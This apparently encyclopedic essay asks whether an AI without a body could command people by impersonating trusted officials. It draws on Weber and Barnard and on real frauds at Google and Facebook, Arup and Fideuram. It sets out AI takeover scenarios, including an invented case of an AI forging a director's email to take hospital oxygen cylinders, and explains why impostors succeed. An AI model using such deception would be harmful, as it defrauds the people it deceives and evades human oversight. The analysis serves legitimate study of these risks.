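# AI impersonation of trusted people as a substitute for identity and legitimacy

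## The objection about identity and the reply from impersonation

AI impersonation is the use of an AI system to pose as a particular person or office-holder, in writing, by voice or on video, so that other people do for the system what they would do for that person. Criminals use it to steal money. It also bears on the older question of how much a capable AI could do in the physical world if it acted against the wishes of the people who run it. Some people think an AI without robots could do little harm, because building, driving, guarding and arresting require a physical body.

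A common answer is that powerful people also rarely do things with their own hands, and instead give orders that others carry out. This shifts the dispute from bodies to whether people would ever obey a machine as they obey a ruler.

### From the missing body to the borrowed name

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably end humanity. They respond to the objection that an AI has no body in an online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* They say an AI that can reach users or the internet could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. It could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker does from a computer. It could also take over robots by hacking or by social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), unless a company had already put it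 in charge of some. They add that a superintelligent system might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some early examples. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although Yudkowsky and Soares say the model had done nothing more deliberate than flatter them. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These models did affect crowds, but the examples are weak evidence that an AI can command people, because nobody made a sacrifice on a machine's instructions. The parade-goers wanted an evening out, and the GPT-4o users wanted their chatbot back.

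The supplement's comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison is more relevant to command. An imprisoned boss cannot physically reach anyone outside, so if he can still command people through messages, giving orders does not depend on having a body in the right place. The same is true of a ruler who never visits the front, or an intelligence officer who directs an informant in a country he has never entered.

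A critic can grant all of this and still reject the conclusion, arguing that people obey human leaders because of a recognised identity and standing, and that an AI has neither. This claimed difference is the identity disanalogy. The boss in his cell has a name that his people know, a record of what happened to those who crossed him, and men outside who will punish disobedience. A president has an office backed by courts, police and a payroll, and an intelligence officer has an agency. All of them lack physical reach when they give the order, but the people who take it have some idea who is giving it and what backs that person. The prison example slightly supports the critic. A boss typically wins his standing in person, before his arrest, so his case is evidence that standing can survive the loss of physical reach, but much weaker evidence that anyone could acquire standing without ever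 having had such reach.

The critic denies that people would follow an AI's orders as they follow a ruler's, without a new payment or threat each time. This objection does not apply to everything on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, because a stranger can pay people, and blackmailers usually prefer to stay anonymous.

The counter-reply can accept the critic's premise that people obey because of who is speaking. An AI could use a name and office that already exist by making its target believe that the person who holds them is speaking. Fraudsters did this in January 2024, when they staged a video call with fake colleagues for an employee of the engineering firm Arup. The impersonation can also exploit fear of the real person's enforcers, because a man who fears his boss's gunmen fears them just as much when the message is forged. The impostor thus gains borrowed authority, which is obedience that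 comes about because the target believes the order comes from someone else who is entitled to give it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention trickery in their answer, but they do not make this argument there.

### Identity, authority and legitimacy

Identity here means the marks that let other people recognise someone from one occasion to the next and connect that person with a past and a position: a name, face, voice, signature, email account or job title. An impostor can copy many of these marks, but the past and the position still belong to the person he copies.

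Authority is narrower than power. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, follows the political scientist Robert Dahl and defines power over someone, roughly, as the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not, whether through wages, threats or manipulation. An AI could therefore have power over people by growing rich and employing them, even if no one thought it had a right to command them. Bales also notes that an AI has reason to direct human labour only while it is capable enough to do so and still weak enough to gain from human help. A system far beyond that range could do the work itself, so its standing among humans would matter less.

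Obedience is one way of complying with authority. In *What is the problem with authority*, the philosopher David Owens holds that a person obeys a command when they are moved by the obligation it imposes because of its source, rather than by the other merits of complying. A driver who turns back because he can see that the road has flooded is using his judgement, while one who turns back because a police officer told him to is obeying. This distinction explains why impersonation takes so little effort. An impostor has to give good reasons to a driver who is weighing them, but a uniform may be enough if the driver is obeying.

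Legitimacy can be a term of praise or a description, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Bales uses it to judge power. On this view, illegitimate power over people is domination, and one plausible sign of it is that the holder could use the power against their interests. Sociologists use the word to describe a shared belief, among the people who obey, that someone is entitled to give orders. Impersonation relies on legitimacy in this descriptive sense, because a false belief about who is speaking can produce the same obedience as a true one for as long as people hold it.

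### Weber's three grounds

The standard account of legitimacy as a belief comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever the basis. It defines a more exact idea, which his translators call imperative control, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A bank that can pressure other banks into a cartel has power over them. It has authority only if it can issue orders, expect the other banks to follow them regardless of content, and supervise the result.

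Weber thought that the relation between a chief and his staff is relatively unstable when it rests only on material advantage, and that even custom, advantage and affection combined are not a reliable basis for it. Normally the staff must also believe that the chief is entitled to command. He allowed that a ruler with loyal guards and helpless subjects may drop the pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects, but the ruler's relation with the guards still has its own basis of legitimacy, and the character of the regime depends on it. The critic can therefore argue that an AI that simply pays people could hire them but, on Weber's account, would struggle to keep an organisation together with wages alone.

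The belief in legitimacy can rest on three grounds:

- **Tradition.** People regard long-standing customs as sacred and accept whoever holds power under them. They owe loyalty to the chief personally, within the limits of custom.
- **Personal charisma.** Followers trust a particular leader because they see heroism, holiness or some other exceptional quality in him.
- **Legal office.** People accept a body of rules and the right of those who hold office under the rules to issue commands. They owe obedience to the rules, and to the official only within the scope of the office.

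In his introduction to the English edition of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Talcott Parsons points out that the holder of a legal office has a defined sphere of competence, and outside it is a private individual with no more authority than anybody else. A traditional chief, by contrast, can claim services that nobody has specified in advance.

An impostor faces a different problem in each case. Legal office looks the easiest to impersonate, because people in a large organisation routinely follow a finance director they have never met and recognise mostly by title and email address. But the false order has to stay within what a finance director may command, and the target's supervisors may notice it. A charismatic leader can demand far more, including duties that nobody had before, but the imitation has to be better because his followers are devoted to him in particular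 and many know his manner well. Weber also wrote that such a leader's authority is likely to disappear if he goes without success for long.

Weber does not require charismatic leaders to be honest. He counts Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among the charismatic types, though he allows that Smith may have been a very sophisticated swindler. The classification depends on how followers regard the leader, so a fraud can have legitimacy in Weber's sense. But Smith's followers were following Smith himself, and there was no other Joseph Smith who could disown him. Someone who impersonates a living person to use their authority always risks being disowned by that person.

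### Barnard's test, and a false order at a depot

Chester Barnard, the president of the telephone company New Jersey Bell, explained authority from the recipient's side in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). *The Theory of Authority and Communication* (Isomura, 2021) summarises his view that authority comes from the consent of individuals and is the character of a communication that the members of an organisation accept. An order has no authority over a recipient who does not accept it, no matter who signed it.

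Barnard gave four conditions for accepting a message as authoritative: the recipient must understand it, believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose, believe it is compatible with his own interests as a whole, and be able to comply. In practice, people do not check these conditions each time. Everyone has what Barnard called a zone of indifference, a range of orders they follow without consciously questioning the authority behind them. The zone is wide for someone whose job has benefits that far outweigh its burdens, and narrow for someone who barely thinks it worth staying.

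In Barnard's account, authority has a subjective side, which is acceptance, and an objective side. *Barnard and the Theory of Authority* (Zanda, 2018) explains that the objective side concerns the organisation, so it matters greatly to executives. People treat messages from a superior position as authoritative, largely regardless of the ability of the person who holds it. If they also respect that person's ability, they will accept orders far outside the range they usually would. An impostor who impersonates a respected executive can therefore get people to accept a wider range of orders than one who impersonates a mediocre executive.

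*The Concept of Authority* objects that superiors do have the last word, which is hard to reconcile with Barnard's view that authority rests entirely on the subordinate's consent. The article tries to resolve this with the work of Herbert Simon, who turned Barnard's zone into a "zone of acceptance". A subordinate decides on different premises at the edge of the zone than inside it, so consent and coercion can exist together. An impostor therefore does better to keep the order ordinary, because an order well inside the zone gives the target little reason to think about who sent it.

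In an invented case, a clerk at a hospital's supply depot gets an AI-written email that seems to come from the operations director. It tells him to hand twelve oxygen cylinders to a courier at four o'clock. The clerk understands the message, believes it is hospital business, sees no conflict with his own interests, and has the cylinders, so he hands them over. All four of Barnard's conditions hold, because the ones about purpose and interest depend on what the clerk believes. By Barnard's test, the order had authority even though the real director knew nothing about it.

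Suppose the AI tries to run the depot. Its next email changes the delivery address for every Friday, and another moves two people to the night shift and stops payment to a supplier. The night staff complain to their manager, the supplier telephones, and an accountant wants a form. The director works down the corridor, so anyone can check the orders in person. Weber defines imperative control as the probability that a group will obey, and it normally depends on a staff who talk to each other and answer to someone. One deceived clerk is obeying even by Weber's definition, but his obedience gives the AI no control over the depot. An impersonator has an easier task under Barnard's account, where a single accepted message is enough for authority. But durable authority means that people obey repeated orders, in public and under challenge, and this requires what Weber describes, a belief that many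 people hold at once and go on holding.

### Copied people, invented people and undisguised machines

Impersonation means posing as a particular real person or office-holder. The impostor immediately gets that person's standing without earning it. The weakness is that anyone who reaches the real person can check with them.

A synthetic persona is an invented person with a name, a history and accounts, who copies nobody in particular, so no real person can deny having sent its messages. But the persona starts with no standing and has to build it, for example by doing useful work or getting others to vouch for it. If colleagues come to trust it for its work, its authority is not strictly borrowed, because they don't take it for someone else with a right to command, though they are still mistaken about what they are trusting. The two methods can also be combined. For example, an invented assistant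 who passes on instructions "from the chairman" is borrowing the chairman's authority.

An AI can also act openly as an AI, which leaves no false identity to expose. It may pay people, persuade them or simply ask, or a human with real authority may tell the staff to follow its instructions. Such an order would give the AI a place under the rules, much as Weber's official has one, and the critic's claim that an AI is nobody would then fail even though the AI had deceived no one. GPT-4o's users knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so their affection for it suggests that people can become attached to a machine as a machine, though it doesn't show that they would take orders from one.

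We need actual cases to decide between the critic and the counter-reply, and in most of them the impostor is a human. Cases with human impostors are good evidence about how targets respond to a false order, but only indirect evidence about what an AI would manage or attempt by itself. To compare cases, we can ask whose authority the impostor used, what the target did and whether it was routine or new to him, how long people kept obeying, and what ended the impersonation. If a fraud ends because someone telephones the real director, we know the borrowed identity failed, but if the fraudster simply leaves with the money, we don't learn how much longer the identity would have held.

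## Business email compromise: payments ordered by a false message

Fraudsters were using email to exploit other people's authority well before software could convincingly copy a face or a voice. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive, supplier or adviser and sends a message directing a payment to himself. He may use a hacked email account or an address that looks like a real one. The definition in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also covers telephone numbers and online meetings, and includes private individuals as well as businesses. IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the FBI collects reports of online crime.

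### Why a message is enough

The owner of a small bakery may both order the flour and pay for it, but a large company divides these jobs. One employee places an order, another confirms that the goods have arrived, and a third, who may never have met anyone from the supplier, sends the money. This third employee has to work from records, taking a known sender's address as evidence that the supplier wrote the message, a plausible reason as evidence of a real debt, and a familiar-looking invoice as evidence that a colleague approved the purchase. When all three look right, the employee following the payment routine treats the request as coming from someone entitled to make it.

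This routine is sensible because most such messages are genuine, and a company that investigated every one would pay its suppliers late. But it mainly tests whether a message resembles earlier genuine ones, which an impostor can imitate. Paying an expected bill is also well within the clerk's "zone of indifference", Barnard's term for the range of orders people follow without questioning the authority behind them.

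According to the FBI, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase in March 2025 when he or she received an email that seemed to come from the title company, a firm that handles paperwork and payments in American property sales. The email contained instructions to wire over $1.3 million to an account that fraudsters were using. The buyer was already committed to a large payment, so the fraudsters only had to change where the money went.

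A title company or supplier can tell customers where to send the money they owe, but it has no general authority to command them. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, obtained more than $120 million by posing as a supplier and telling its customers where to send their payments.

### The false Quanta

Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer, sold servers to Google and Facebook. Rimasauskas registered a company with the same name in Latvia and opened accounts for it at Latvian and Cypriot banks, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*. LSM, the Latvian public broadcaster, reported that company records linked the Latvian firm to an apartment building in Daugavpils.

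Employees and agents of Google and Facebook then received emails that seemed to come from Quanta's staff. They followed the emails' instructions and paid money their companies owed Quanta into the Latvian company's accounts. It is not clear who wrote the emails. The Lithuania Tribune's *Court rules to extradite Google, Facebook fraud suspect to US* quotes a Lithuanian court as saying that Rimasauskas acted with "other unidentified persons".

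Rimasauskas also had to deceive the banks, which might have asked why such large sums were passing through an obscure company's accounts. He arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters that appeared to carry the signatures of Google and Facebook executives or agents, along with the companies' stamps. He was therefore impersonating the two customers as well as their supplier. He quickly moved the money on to accounts in several countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong.

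Prosecutors alleged a similar deception of banks in a smaller case. In *Four Defendants Arrested For Multimillion Dollar Fraud And Money Laundering Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York alleged that emailed requests had obtained over $5.4 million in transfers in the spring of 2021. Prosecutors said the defendants lied about what the transfers were for when banks froze some of the money or tried to recover it.

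Press reports differ on what Google and Facebook thought they were paying for. The Quint's *Man pleads guilty to scamming Google, Facebook* describes payments for work that never took place. Prosecutors, relying on the indictment to which Rimasauskas pleaded guilty, say the companies owed the money for real goods and services and sent it to the wrong firm. This helps explain why the scheme worked. A fraudster collecting an invented debt has to convince a company that it ordered and received something. Rimasauskas could rely on genuine orders, deliveries and approvals, and had to fake only the identity of the company receiving the money.

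Lithuanian authorities arrested him in March 2017 and extradited him that August. He at first denied the allegations but pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in March 2019. That December a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution. Prosecutors had put the total at over $100 million when he was arrested and over $120 million at sentencing. The higher figure is consistent with The Baltic Times' *Lithuanian accused of swindling Facebook, Google handed over to US officials* (2017), which reports that a Lithuanian appeals court put the amounts at $23.26 million from Google and $98.88 million from Facebook.

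Rimasauskas didn't keep all of the money. *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*, the announcement of his arrest by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, said that quick action by the companies and their banks had helped to recover much of it. In statements to Roberts (2017), published in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*, Facebook said it had recovered the bulk of its money shortly after the incident, and Google said it had recouped its funds. Even so, employees had made the payments because they trusted a false message.

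### Why it lasted about two years

The trade news site CyberScoop reported that prosecutors dated the scheme from about 2013 to October 2015. It probably lasted that long at two of the world's most technically capable companies mainly because both regularly did multimillion-dollar business with Quanta, so a large payment in its name was unremarkable. The Latvian company's name also matched Quanta's, so an employee who compared the supplier on the invoice with the account holder might have seen nothing wrong.

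Later payments may also have been easier to obtain than the first. Once a company accepts a change to a supplier's bank details, staff may keep paying into the new account without another false message. Prosecutors announced totals rather than individual payments, so it is hard to tell how often the fraudsters had to repeat the deception.

Each company may also have been fooled for less than the full two years. The Quint, citing *The New York Times*, dates the Google payments to 2013 and the Facebook payments to 2015. If those dates are right, the scheme was two separate frauds. It would then be good evidence that an impostor can reuse a borrowed name on a new target, but weak evidence that he can keep one target obedient for long.

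Victims' silence makes this fraud easier, because a company that has never heard of the Latvian Quanta has no particular reason to look for it. Roberts found no public disclosure of the fraud by either company, and wrote that executives are often reluctant to discuss such attacks, partly because of the stigma. One of Roberts's sources said the Justice Department learned that Google was a victim during the investigation that led to the arrest, although Google said it had promptly alerted the authorities.

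A fraud that redirects payments on a real debt risks exposure because the real supplier is still waiting for its money. Quanta would probably have asked about unpaid bills eventually, and its customers would then have found payments in their records that Quanta had never received. It is unclear whether this exposed Rimasauskas. Google said only that it had detected the fraud against its vendor management team, and Facebook did not explain how it found out. The impersonation and the payments had stopped by late 2015, more than a year before his arrest.

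### How common the fraud is

The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of $3,046,598,558. Only investment fraud cost complainants more. Business email compromise made up about 2.5 per cent of all complaints to the centre but nearly 15 per cent of the losses, and the average loss was about $123,000. The totals have been fairly stable:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
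|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

The FBI linked only 135 of the 2025 business email compromise complaints to AI, with losses of about $30.3 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the money lost. That is almost certainly an undercount, because the FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI, and recipients of a well-written email usually cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. The FBI says that many victims of investment fraud, similarly, do not realise how far AI may be involved. Even so, business email compromise was already costing billions of dollars a year before most victims had any reason to mention AI.

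The totals have other gaps. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. The FBI also gives each complaint a single crime type, so some false payment instructions may be counted under other headings, such as real-estate fraud or phishing. The figures show that impersonation works often enough to support a large criminal trade. But nobody counts the false messages that employees ignore or report to a colleague, so the success rate per message is unknown and could be very low.

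Reported losses can also differ from what fraudsters keep. In 2025 the FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money acted in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and got 58 per cent of the money frozen. These figures cover several kinds of fraud, and the FBI does not publish a separate rate for business email compromise.

In the Missouri case, such a freeze exposed another false instruction. The FBI team got the receiving account frozen and learned that its owner was also a fraud victim, whom someone had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government office in Oregon, believing a false message, wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm that the instructions were valid. They were fraudulent, and the sending bank was able to recall the money.

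### The authority of a role

The people who paid the false Quanta had probably never heard of Rimasauskas, and would have had no reason to obey him if they had. In that sense he was as much a nobody to them as the critic says an AI would be. He did not need a cloned voice, because the authority came from the role of a supplier with an unpaid bill. Google and Facebook had already decided what their staff should do when such a supplier asked for payment, so Rimasauskas only had to make his company appear to be one.

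The impersonated role, like Weber's legal office, needs no personal following. A clerk who pays a false supplier is trying to obey his employer's rules but is mistaken about who is asking. This weakens the claim that an AI could never get people to act because it has no recognised standing of its own. A company's payment rules give standing to anyone who seems to hold the right role, and an AI can write a convincing email.

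The critic can fairly reply, though, that the clerk never accepted the impostor as a leader. He carried out an instruction that his real employer had authorised in advance, and the impostor supplied only one false detail. The false Quanta could redirect a payment, but even a better forgery could not have given it the power to order Facebook's engineers to shut down a data centre or its guards to detain a visitor, because the real Quanta, as a supplier, had no such authority.

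Impersonating someone in a narrow role can still gain an impostor a great deal if the role involves handling something valuable. Rimasauskas obtained over $120 million through instructions about where to send payments. Whoever holds stolen money can use it to hire people who neither know nor care where it came from, but those people would be working for wages, and the impostor would have needed the false identity only to get the money.

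The case is also only partial evidence of what software could do alone. An AI could have written the emails and drafted the forged contracts, but Rimasauskas also registered a company and controlled bank accounts in its name. An AI would need some way to receive the money, perhaps through a human accomplice or a deceived account holder like the one in the Missouri case. Someone who wants an act outside the ordinary payment routine has to pose as a person with wider powers, such as a senior executive, and an employee who receives an unusual order from an executive is more likely to want to see or hear the person giving it.

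## The Arup video call of January 2024

Fraudsters posing as Arup's chief financial officer in Britain messaged an employee in the finance department of the firm's Hong Kong office, asking him to send money. He did not trust the message at first, but he sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to accounts they had chosen after a video call on which he seemed to see the officer and several colleagues.

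Unlike the companies that paid the false Quanta, Arup did not owe the money it sent, so the fraudsters had to invent a reason for the payments as well as supply the bank details. They did this by posing as someone senior enough to order an unusual, confidential payment.

### From the first message to the police report

Most of the public account comes from the Hong Kong police, who briefed reporters on 4 February 2024 without naming the firm. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Secretary for Security to a legislator that June, gives a more careful version. According to the reply, the fraud began with a phishing email, a message that pretends to come from a trusted sender. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* dates the email to mid-January and says it concerned a secret transaction.

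The email invited the employee to a group video conference. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the fraudsters called it an encrypted meeting and that it included four to six other people. Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, citing CNN, which cited the police, reports that he was suspicious at first but felt reassured when he saw and heard people he took for colleagues.

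The public broadcaster RTHK (2024) reported from the police briefing that the employee was the only real person on the call. The others were deepfakes, synthetic video and audio that imitate real people. The fake chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it abruptly. More instructions came later by instant message. Within about a week the employee had made 15 transfers, averaging roughly HK$13 million each, to five local bank accounts.

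The employee learned the truth when he contacted head office. The Standard says he did so a week after his last payment, but Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, says the company began its inquiries only a week after the first message. The police received a report on 29 January, so the employee probably trusted the fake CFO for one to two weeks. By then all the money was gone, the police told AFP in a story published by Hong Kong Free Press.

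In May 2024, Arup confirmed that it was the victim. It said the fraudsters had used fake voices and images but had not compromised its internal systems. Arup would not confirm the size of the loss at the time, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*.

### A recording rather than a conversation

The police believe that the fraudsters recorded the video in advance, and according to the government's reply, there was "actually no interaction" between the fraudsters and the employee during the meeting. Some accounts suggest instead that the fraudsters impersonated the executives live. ETC Journal (2025), for example, describes a real-time deepfake meeting with several participants.

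Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent in the police's cybersecurity division, gave a similar account in February. He believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos and used AI to add fake voices. Hong Kong Free Press quotes him as saying they found their material on YouTube, while RTHK reports that they based the fakes on genuine past online conferences. These accounts are compatible if the conferences were public, and the government's reply refers to public clips.

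The Standard reports that the fraudsters asked the employee to introduce himself briefly and gave him no other chance to interact. A recording can leave a gap for an introduction, because the same next line can follow almost any reply. The introduction may explain why Yang (2024), in *Deepfake video scams prompt police warning*, writes that he "interacted" with the apparent executives, while also reporting that the fakes avoided extended conversation.

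The police account is a reconstruction, because the police had not arrested anyone who could tell them how the fraudsters made the video or ran the call. It also covers only the group meeting. The Standard says that the false officer communicated with other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, but does not say whether those calls were also recordings. A person or program also had to send the employee his later instructions.

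The recording couldn't answer a question, so the employee could have exposed it without any skill at spotting fakes. The fraudsters therefore needed a meeting in which the target would not ask questions. The Standard quotes a senior inspector, Tyler Chan, as saying that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them, and that they claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions. The impersonated officer's rank thus made the order acceptable and also discouraged the employee from saying anything that would have exposed the recording.

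Fraudsters used a similar method in Hong Kong that May. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes, and was told to transfer nearly HK$4 million. According to the government's reply, the police again suspected that the fraudsters had played altered public videos during the meeting. If they are right, a recording can hold a target's attention for nearly half an hour, at least when the target expects mainly to listen.

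### Why a group of familiar faces persuaded him

Office workers know that criminals can forge an email, but in January 2024 far fewer would have suspected a moving, talking colleague on a video call. The Hong Kong police had not seen a fraud that used a fake group video conference before. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). He said that sounds and images matter a great deal to people, and that the technology exploits this.

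The impostors also used false corroboration, in which a second fake or invented person confirms what the first one said. The fake colleagues may not have needed to say much, because by attending the meeting and not objecting they implied that the chief financial officer was real and his order legitimate. To doubt the call, the employee would have had to suspect that several people he recognised were all fake, or all part of a crime, which probably seemed less likely than a secret transaction.

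This reasoning is sensible when the witnesses are independent. Suppose a familiar face on a call has a one in ten chance of being fake. Someone who treats three such faces as separate pieces of evidence will put the chance that all three are fake at one in a thousand. But if the same fraudster would have made all three, they are either all fake or all real, and the chance is still one in ten. The target becomes more confident with each extra face, even though he has no more evidence than the first one gave him.

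At the briefing, Baron Chan said people had assumed that such frauds happened only in one-to-one calls, and that they now had to be careful in large meetings as well. China Daily (2024) reports that the employee's suspicions waned once he saw the officer "along with several" colleagues, so the group's effect can't be separated from the officer's in this one case.

Yang reports a case in the Chinese city of Xi'an in which impersonating one person was enough. A finance employee surnamed Zhang sent 1.86 million yuan (about $258,000) after a video call with someone who looked and sounded like her boss and said he needed the money urgently. The Arup fraudsters obtained about a hundred times as much from an employee who already had doubts. Impersonating a group plausibly helps most when the sum is that large and the employee is already suspicious, but two cases aren't enough to establish this.

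A meeting with finance colleagues also made the secrecy look more normal. A secret payment requested by email is a familiar warning sign. When the request comes in a closed meeting, the employee can see himself as one of the few people the firm trusts with it. Asking anyone else then looks like a breach of confidence, even though that is what he needs to do. In Barnard's terms, the order began near the edge of the employee's zone of indifference, and the meeting moved it closer to the middle.

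The messages to other staff may have helped the fraud in another way. The Standard reports that these colleagues were also deceived, so if the employee had asked one of them whether the chief financial officer had been in touch, he could have received an honest yes. A deceived colleague would have been more convincing than a deepfake, because the employee could question the colleague in person and find nothing wrong. The police have not said whether any such conversation took place.

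Arup says in its *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) that the criminals used "fake voice, signatures and images", so the deception may have involved more than faces and voices. The police accounts do not mention signatures, and Arup does not explain what the fraudsters signed. If they forged payment approvals, the video would have persuaded the employee while the documents satisfied the firm's procedures. Arup says that the attack led it to review its governance and processes thoroughly, as one would expect if the weakness lay in how people approved payments rather than in its computers.

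### The money and the missing culprits

Arup (2024) reported that the fraud and associated costs came to £25.4 million. That is more than the stolen HK$200 million, which Dezeen converts to about £20 million, and there is no sign in the figure that Arup had recovered much by then. The Financial Times called it one of the biggest known deepfake frauds, according to Dezeen, though the private bank Fideuram lost more to someone posing as a chief executive.

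The trade magazine Building reports that Arup's accounts for the year to March 2025 described the incident as resolved and recorded no exceptional item for it. Building does not specify whether that means Arup recovered money, settled an insurance claim or simply closed its books on the loss.

The police told AFP in February 2024 that they had arrested nobody, and the government said in June that the police were still investigating. RTTNews reported six arrests, but this contradicts what the police told AFP, and RTTNews may have confused this case with others. There seems to have been no later announcement of arrests or recovered money in this case.

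### An executive's authority for a week or two

The case supports the counter-reply more strongly than the false Quanta did, because the Arup employee believed he was taking orders from a superior. He accepted an unusual instruction because of who seemed to be giving it, and he kept following instructions sent by instant message after the video call ended. The fraudsters did not need to break into Arup's systems, because the employee had real authority to move the firm's money and used it for them.

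It also shows that a copy of a particular person can have the authority of that person's office. The employee would not act on an email in the officer's name, but did act after seeing and hearing what appeared to be the officer. The call provided the recognised identity that the critic asks for, in the sense that the employee correctly recognised whose face it was and was wrong only about who controlled it.

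But the fraud depended on secrecy, so the false officer could not have run the finance department, just as the AI in the invented case could not have run the hospital depot. Any order he gave openly might have reached someone who knew the real officer's plans. One deceived person made all 15 transfers for what he thought was a single piece of business. They therefore fit one-shot impersonation, even though they look like repeated obedience. In one-shot impersonation, the false identity has to last only until one act or a short series of acts is done.

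The impostor's authority lasted until someone checked the order through a contact he had not supplied. Head office could tell the employee that the order was false, so he could discover the fraud without a deepfake detector or help from the police. He could probably have made that check on the first day. Zhang, in Xi'an, called her real boss soon after paying, and the police and banks saved 1.56 million of the 1.86 million yuan. At Arup the check came after the last transfer, when the fraudsters had already taken HK$200 million.

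The real chief financial officer could disown the order, which protected his authority but not the money. An impostor who wants only one irreversible act can succeed even if he is exposed afterward. To keep commanding the same people, he would have to remain undetected, since the false chief financial officer could no longer command Arup's staff once they knew about him.

Human criminals seem to have run the fraud, and AI supplied the likenesses. Somebody had to choose the firm, find out which colleagues the employee would recognise, write the instructions and control five bank accounts in Hong Kong. Nothing in the police account suggests that software did this on its own. Greig later made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, though he didn't find it very convincing. His experiment suggests that producing a likeness was becoming easy compared with the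 rest of the work.

The case is therefore direct evidence that a person will follow a synthetic executive's orders, but not that an AI could organise the rest of the fraud. An AI that could converse in the officer's voice would not depend on the employee staying quiet, but it would still have to stop him from calling head office or finish before he did.

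## The false chief executive and the false lawyer: Fideuram and the $129 million indictment

In February 2026 fraudsters deceived the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. Unlike the employee deceived at Arup, who could send the firm's money himself, the chairman had no part in running the bank's payments, but he passed the fraudsters' order on to colleagues who did. Fideuram sent about €95 million abroad.

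That November, American prosecutors accused three men of taking part in a scheme that obtained about $129 million from companies around the world. In both cases, a false chief executive introduced a false lawyer, who supplied the bank details.

### A message, a voice and eleven documents

On 23 February Paolo Molesini, Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone who claimed to be Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, but was not using Messina's usual number. According to Open's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), the false Messina said that a lawyer would soon call about buying an international bank. He said Fideuram would have to buy it because Intesa could not do so directly, as a leak might lead Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, to block the deal.

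Molesini found this plausible because leaks had ended another deal involving the insurer Generali some months earlier. The fraudsters may not have needed inside knowledge for this part of the story, since the press had covered the Generali affair.

The next call came from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) recounts that Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised his voice, but the fraudsters had copied it with AI. The real Nastasi knew nothing about the deal. The false lawyer sent eleven documents, including a confidentiality agreement and a special power of attorney, which lets one person act for another in a particular matter. The power of attorney appeared to have Messina's signature. Details of the receiving accounts followed.

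The false Messina, who gave the order, seems to have communicated only in writing, so he needed only a name and a believable reason for using a new number. The familiar voice therefore belonged to the man who confirmed the order.

### From the chairman to the treasury

Molesini still needed someone to make the payments. La Verità's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* reports that he was a non-executive director without operational functions, so on Weber's account of legal office, Molesini's title alone did not entitle him to order transfers.

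The fraudsters got around this by approaching the treasury too. On the same day, someone posing as Lino Mainolfi, Fideuram's own chief executive, told the head of treasury and payments that Molesini would soon call to arrange "urgent and confidential" transfers. Molesini then asked for the transfers, and Fideuram's staff made them.

The fraudsters could thus use the chairman's real authority without imitating him. A suspicious colleague who called Molesini back on his office number or walked into his room would have found the real chairman, asking in good faith for the money to be sent. Confirming that the order came from him would not have exposed the fraud, because he had already been deceived. Someone had to check with the real Messina, Nastasi or Mainolfi. La Verità notes that a phone call to Messina or Nastasi could have stopped the fraud.

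The treasury probably obeyed the false order because of both Molesini's real authority as chairman and authority borrowed from Mainolfi, but it is hard to say how much was due to Molesini's own standing. He was senior and his colleagues knew him, but the head of treasury also had reason to believe that the chief executive, who ran the bank, had approved the payments. It is also unclear which other officials had to authorise them.

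### Nine days at most, and three sets of figures

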